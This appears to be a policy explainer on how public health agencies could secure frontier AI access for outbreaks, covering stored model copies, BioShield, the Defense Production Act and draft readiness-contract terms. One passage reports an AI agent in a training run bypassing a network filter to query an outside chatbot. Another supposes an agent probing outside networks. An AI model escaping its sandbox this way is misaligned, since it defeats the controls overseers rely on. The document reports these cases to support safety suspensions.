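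An old model doesn't get worse at a job it already does well. If it sorted clinic reports accurately in 2026, it should sort similar reports just as accurately in 2028. A frozen version is an advantage in disease surveillance, because a change in the weekly case count can't come from a change in the model. Using an older model does more harm in work where newer models are improving quickly, such as planning a long series of analyses. The stored model also won't have been trained on papers published later, though scientists can supply them through a search tool.

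The agency could replace its copy regularly, much as a stockpile manager replaces expiring vaccine. If the best score keeps rising by 14 points a year, and the agency receives the best model every T years, its average lag is:

14 × T ÷ 2 = 7T points

A copy replaced every two years lags by an average of 14 points. Replacing it every six months cuts the lag to 3.5 points, but the agency then has to repeat its tests twice a year and protect a new, valuable file each time. Developers would also be more reluctant to hand over their newest weights than those of a model they were about to retire.

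Before paying for a stored copy, the agency should compare it with the models it can download for free. Open-weight developers have often caught up with older closed models, and if they do so again within two years, the agency will have paid for only a temporary advantage. A stored copy is most useful as a backup when the main service fails.

### Can BioShield money buy software?

The US government can use Project BioShield money to buy software only if the software is a medical device. The statute defines a "security countermeasure" as a drug, biological product or device that meets the programme's other conditions. Under US law, a device can include software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but Congress has excluded several kinds, including some programs that give doctors recommendations whose basis they can check for themselves.

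A program that reads chest scans for signs of inhaled anthrax could qualify if it also met the approval conditions, because the seller intends it to diagnose a disease and the government lists anthrax as a material threat. A model that proposes antibodies to scientists probably couldn't qualify, because it neither diagnoses nor treats anyone. BioShield could still buy the resulting antibody. Software that looks for clusters of illness in clinic reports is harder to classify. It informs officials about a population and doesn't diagnose a patient, which suggests that it isn't a device, but the answer could depend on what the seller claims it does.

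A general-purpose chatbot is the least likely to qualify, because its developer doesn't sell it for a medical use. Even if an agency paid the developer to make a diagnostic version, the approval process would be hard to apply to a product that changes every few months. Since 2022 the FDA has had explicit authority to approve a plan for future changes together with the device, so a company can make those changes without a new application. Replacing the underlying model would probably go beyond such a plan.

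The Strategic National Stockpile has a slightly wider scope, since its statute mentions "other supplies" alongside drugs, vaccines and devices. A lawyer could argue that software is a supply, but the surrounding words suggest physical goods such as protective equipment. An agency would have a stronger legal basis if it used the health department's separate authority to fund research tools, or bought access with its ordinary budget.

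### Why access can fail during an outbreak

An agency that pays for a hosted model can lose access to it when it is needed, most often because the developer has retired it. Developers withdraw old models to free processors for new ones, and a model in use at the start of a year-long epidemic could easily be withdrawn before the end. Anthropic's published policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In November 2025 the company also promised to preserve the weights of those models for as long as it exists. That makes it possible to bring a model back, but doesn't oblige Anthropic to do so during an outbreak.

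The model may also refuse a question even when the service is running normally. GPT-6 Astra refuses more biology questions than GPT-Rosalind-6, so an agency that tested the restricted Rosalind model and then had to fall back on the ordinary Astra model would discover the difference during the outbreak. The developer can also change the safeguards during an outbreak. If somebody misuses a model to work on the spreading virus, its developer has good reason to tighten the safeguards on the same questions that vaccine designers are asking.

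Computing capacity can run short for reasons unrelated to disease, such as a popular product launch. If a laboratory needs 4,000 processor-hours to design antibodies and the supplier can spare only 1,000 a day, a job that should have taken one day takes four. A laboratory that holds the model's weights has the same problem if it cannot rent enough suitable processors to run them.

Developers also sometimes suspend a service. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended in 2026. Anthropic released a newer version, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, but a health agency that had tested only the older version would need to repeat its checks before relying on the new one during an outbreak.

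A model can stay available and still lose the function that an agency needs, as OpenAI's pause in September shows. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and by early October it had not announced an end to the pause.

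The press described this mainly as a pause in training, and OpenAI still launched GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October, so its biology customers may have noticed little. A similar pause that reached customers would be serious for biodefence, because an agent without tools cannot search a sequence database or run a protein-design program. It could still discuss results that someone pasted in, so an agency whose contract promised only "access to the model" would have no grounds for complaint.

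The government can also interrupt its own access. When President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February, some health officials lost access to a working model within days, for reasons unrelated to its performance.

### What is a year of readiness worth?

Most of these failures are cheaper to prevent than to repair, but a government still has to decide how much to pay. A yearly fee F is worth paying if:

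F < p × d × v

Here p is the chance in any year of an outbreak in which the model would help, d is the number of days by which it would bring forward the first doses, and v is the value of each of those days. The numbers that follow are invented. Let p be 5%, d be 10 days and v be $20 million. The most the agency should pay is then:

0.05 × 10 × $20 million = $10 million a year

On these assumptions, each extra day saved raises the limit by $1 million.

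d is the weak point in the sum because a faster design doesn't always mean an earlier vaccine. Suppose that design takes 30 days without the model and 20 days with it, and that laboratory testing then takes 40 days. The tested design is ready on day 70 without the model and on day 60 with it. Meanwhile, a factory clears its production line and obtains materials, and manufacture can't begin until the factory is ready too.

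| Invented case | Manufacture starts without the model | With the model | Days saved | Highest fee worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory ready on day 40 | Day 70 | Day 60 | 10 | $10 million |
| Factory ready on day 65 | Day 70 | Day 65 | 5 | $5 million |
| Factory ready on day 75 | Day 75 | Day 75 | 0 | Nothing |
| Factory ready on day 40; better designs cut testing to 25 days | Day 70 | Day 45 | 25 | $25 million |
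| Factory ready on day 40; weaker designs stretch testing to 55 days | Day 70 | Day 75 | −5 | Nothing |

When the factory isn't ready until day 75, the model's early result can't be used until then. Money spent on the factory would do more good, and would also make the model worth paying for next time. The fourth case is the most encouraging for AI, because a model that halves the number of bad candidates could save more time in the laboratory than at the design stage. In the last case, the model slows the laboratory down by producing plausible designs faster than they can be tested and rejected.

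The sum so far treats the agency as though it had no access to the model without the fee. In reality it could take out an ordinary subscription and hope for the best. Suppose ordinary access works in 80% of outbreaks and a readiness contract raises that to 95%. The contract is responsible only for the difference:

0.05 × (0.95 − 0.80) × 10 × $20 million = $1.5 million a year

An ordinary subscription already provides $8 million of expected benefit, so the agency would overpay if it gave the developer $10 million to reserve the same service. If ordinary access worked only half the time, the contract would be worth up to $4.5 million. Officials can get some idea of how often access works by recording outages and refusals during normal work.

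The value of a day also depends on the stage of the epidemic. If cases double every ten days, a treatment that arrives ten days sooner can be used when the epidemic is half the size. After the peak, the same ten days are worth much less. Since p is a guess, an agency should check whether it would still sign if the true chance were half as large.

### Can the Defense Production Act move an agency up the queue?

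An agency that hasn't reserved AI in advance may be able to use the Defense Production Act to get ahead of other customers. Congress passed the Act in 1950 for the Korean War. Its definition of national defence has since grown to include emergency preparedness, and both the first Trump and the Biden administrations used it in the COVID-19 pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) mentions priority for vaccine-related contracts among those uses.

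Title I of the Act lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other orders. According to the legal publication Lawfare, agencies rely heavily on this power and already use it to buy software and IT services. Applied to a frontier model, it would give the government priority access to the same service other customers get.

The case for using priority orders on computing is at least as strong, since cloud companies sell processor time as a standard service. However, an order only moves existing capacity from one customer to another. If the displaced customer is designing a vaccine against the same virus, the country may gain nothing. When two orders with the same priority rating conflict, the Commerce Department's rules give precedence to the one due first, even if the other would be more useful.

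The health secretary administers the priority system for health resources, and the commerce secretary administers it for most other goods and services. An outbreak team that needs cloud computing might therefore have to go through the Commerce Department, which has little expertise in viruses. In some emergencies, a supplier may have only six hours to accept or reject an order.

Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which could mean ordering a cloud company to set aside part of a data centre. The law firm Jones Walker describes this power as largely untested since the Korean War. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without disrupting normal distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship.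 A shortage of advanced processors in a severe pandemic might meet both tests, but a health department's wish for faster chatbot answers probably would not.

### What a priority order probably can't demand

A developer's strongest reply to an order concerns the terms of sale. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms, or if the order is for something the supplier doesn't provide. A developer that forbids all customers from using its model to enhance a virus could argue that the ban is one of its regular terms, and that an unrestricted model is a different product. The government could answer that the service is the same and only the permitted uses have changed. No court has settled the point. When the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February, some experts called such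 a use unprecedented, Grantham-Philips reports in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. Lawfare reports that the administration apparently dropped the threat days later.

An order to retrain the model would be harder still to defend. Retraining a model to remove its refusals takes new work and produces new weights, which looks much more like making a new product than serving an existing one sooner. The government could cite the Act's definition of services, which includes the development of critical technology items. But courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency a power of great economic or political importance, and a power to redesign AI models would probably count.

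The Act bars the government from using Title I to make a private company assist in any way with biological or chemical warfare capabilities unless the president or a cabinet-level official personally authorises it. Defensive work is not the same as a weapons programme, but a developer could invoke this limit if it were ordered to use its model to work out how to make a virus resist a stockpiled drug. The agency would be wise to obtain the authorisation before issuing such an order.

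The Act also no longer allows the government to seize the weights. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Wilfully refusing to obey a valid Title I order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term might deter its executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

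### Are the powers in force now?

The Act is in force until 11 December 2026. Congress extended it from 30 September in a section of its stopgap funding law (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 September (Mondaq, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026).

Congress may well grant another short extension. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes a further stopgap into January or March 2027 as one of the likely outcomes for the laws and funding that expire that day. But the Act has lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. If an outbreak had begun during a lapse, an agency relying solely on a priority order would have had no power to issue one.

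In April, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years and narrow Title I. The president could use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That would include a serious outbreak once the health secretary had declared a public health emergency, but might not include a drill between emergencies or reserving computing for an agency before anyone was ill. A separate proposal in the text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. As of August, nobody had introduced a matching renewal bill in the Senate.

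A few sections of the Defense Production Act never expire. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists them, including the one on voluntary agreements, which lets competing companies plan together with some protection from antitrust law. The administration invoked that section for munitions in June, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The government also set up an agreement in 2020 for medical supplies in a pandemic. AI developers and cloud companies could use such an agreement to decide in advance who would lend processors to an outbreak team, and who would take over if another company suspended its service. Any company could decline to join, but a plan that companies helped to write is more likely to work on the first day than an order they have never seen.

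Title III of the Act also lets the government make loans, purchases and purchase commitments to expand production, and Congress set aside $1 billion for such purchases in 2025. In *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, Roll Call (2026) describes the money going to a gas pipeline, power lines and coal plants, after the president determined that natural gas and grid equipment were essential to national defence. He could in principle make the same finding about computing for outbreaks. But spending more than $50 million on one shortfall normally takes an act of Congress, and a new data centre would be built too late for an epidemic already under way.

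### A readiness contract in plain words

A contract signed before the outbreak can settle most of the questions that a priority order leaves open. The table gives draft terms for one between a public health agency and a frontier developer. The numbers are illustrative, and the last column shows which terms already exist in a real agreement or standard clause and which are only proposed here.

| Term | Draft wording | Real or proposed? |
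|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | The agency names 40 users and 20 reserves. The developer checks them within 30 days and keeps their accounts active. | **Real:** vetting, in OpenAI's biology terms. **Proposed:** the reserve list |
| Safeguard settings | The model answers at least 95% of an agreed set of legitimate questions and refuses an agreed set of forbidden ones. The developer warns the agency before it changes the settings. | **Real:** notice of some changes, in GSA's clause. **Proposed:** the test and the advance warning |
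| Reserved computing | The developer provides the agreed capacity within four hours of a request and maintains it for up to 90 days. | **Real:** for vaccine plants under EU FAB, and for ordinary cloud computing. **Proposed:** for a frontier model in an outbreak |
| Tools | Access includes the databases and design programs listed in the contract. | **Proposed** |
| Drills | Twice a year, without warning, the agency sets users an unfamiliar problem and times the whole response. | **Real:** undisclosed test viruses, in DARPA's antibody programme. **Proposed:** for access to AI |
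| Fallback model | A second model, from another developer, passes the same tests and takes part in every drill. | **Real:** best efforts to offer a successor when a model retires, in GSA's clause. **Proposed:** the independent second model |
| Notice of withdrawal | The developer gives 180 days' notice before it retires the model and doesn't retire it during a declared outbreak. | **Real:** 30 days' notice before a replacement, in GSA's clause. **Proposed:** the longer period and the outbreak rule |
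| Safety suspension | The developer may stop an unsafe model at once. It tells the agency why within 24 hours and helps it switch to the fallback. | **Real:** the right to suspend, in OpenAI's biology terms. **Proposed:** the explanation and the help |
| Payment | The agency pays half the fee in January and a quarter after each successful drill. | **Real:** milestone payments, in BARDA's contracts. **Proposed:** payment for AI drills |
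| Cancellation | An agency that leaves early without fault by the developer pays six more months of the fee. | **Proposed** |

The agency should write the safeguard questions itself and keep some of them secret, because a developer that has seen them all could adjust the model to pass. The legitimate questions should be ones that come up in real outbreak work, such as which parts of a virus's surface change least. The list of forbidden questions is just as important, because without it a developer could meet the 95% target by switching off its safeguards altogether, which would make a stolen login far more dangerous.

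A fallback is valuable only if it fails at different times from the main model. Suppose each of two models is unavailable in 10% of outbreaks. If the failures are independent, both are unavailable in only 1%. But if half of each model's failures come from a cloud provider they share, both are unavailable in at least 5%. Choosing developers that use different data centres reduces that risk. It doesn't help if a government order bans one developer while the other has suspended its service, so an open-weight model stored on the agency's own machines would be a sensible third choice, even if it were two years behind the frontier.

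An agency will want the contract to impose heavy penalties for any interruption, but a developer facing those penalties might keep an unsafe model running. If an AI agent starts probing outside networks while it works on a vaccine, the agency should want the developer to stop it. It would be fairer to reduce the fee for each day of a safety suspension and reserve damages for unjustified interruptions, such as withdrawing the model to serve a better-paying customer.

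Pentagon laboratories would have to draft much of this themselves. Lugo and Davis took an invented AI purchase and an ordinary software purchase through the department's standard software-buying process. They found weak or missing direction on training data, tracing a model's origins, when to retrain it and how to handle drifting performance. Supplementary guidance filled some of the gaps, but officials would have to find and interpret it locally. The test covered planning documents and didn't follow a real purchase, so an experienced office might do better than the rules suggest.

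Preparing early has some political support. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for secure access to state-of-the-art systems, and for datasets, testbeds and experts to be in place before a crisis. It doesn't propose contract terms or a budget for access.

A few million dollars a year may not persuade a developer that sells to millions of people to sign. Several agencies could make the contract more attractive by buying together and using one set of tests. CEPI or the EU's HERA could join them, but each government would then want to know who gets access first if an outbreak reaches them all at once. The EU's vaccine agreements settle this in advance by giving the EU priority, and a shared AI contract would have to be as explicit about how the reserved hours are divided.

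The agency would also have to remove access for users who leave, pay for laboratory time during drills and send the developer a clear account of what went wrong. If the first drill produces good designs in two days but no laboratory bench is free for three weeks, the agency should spend its next million dollars on the laboratory.
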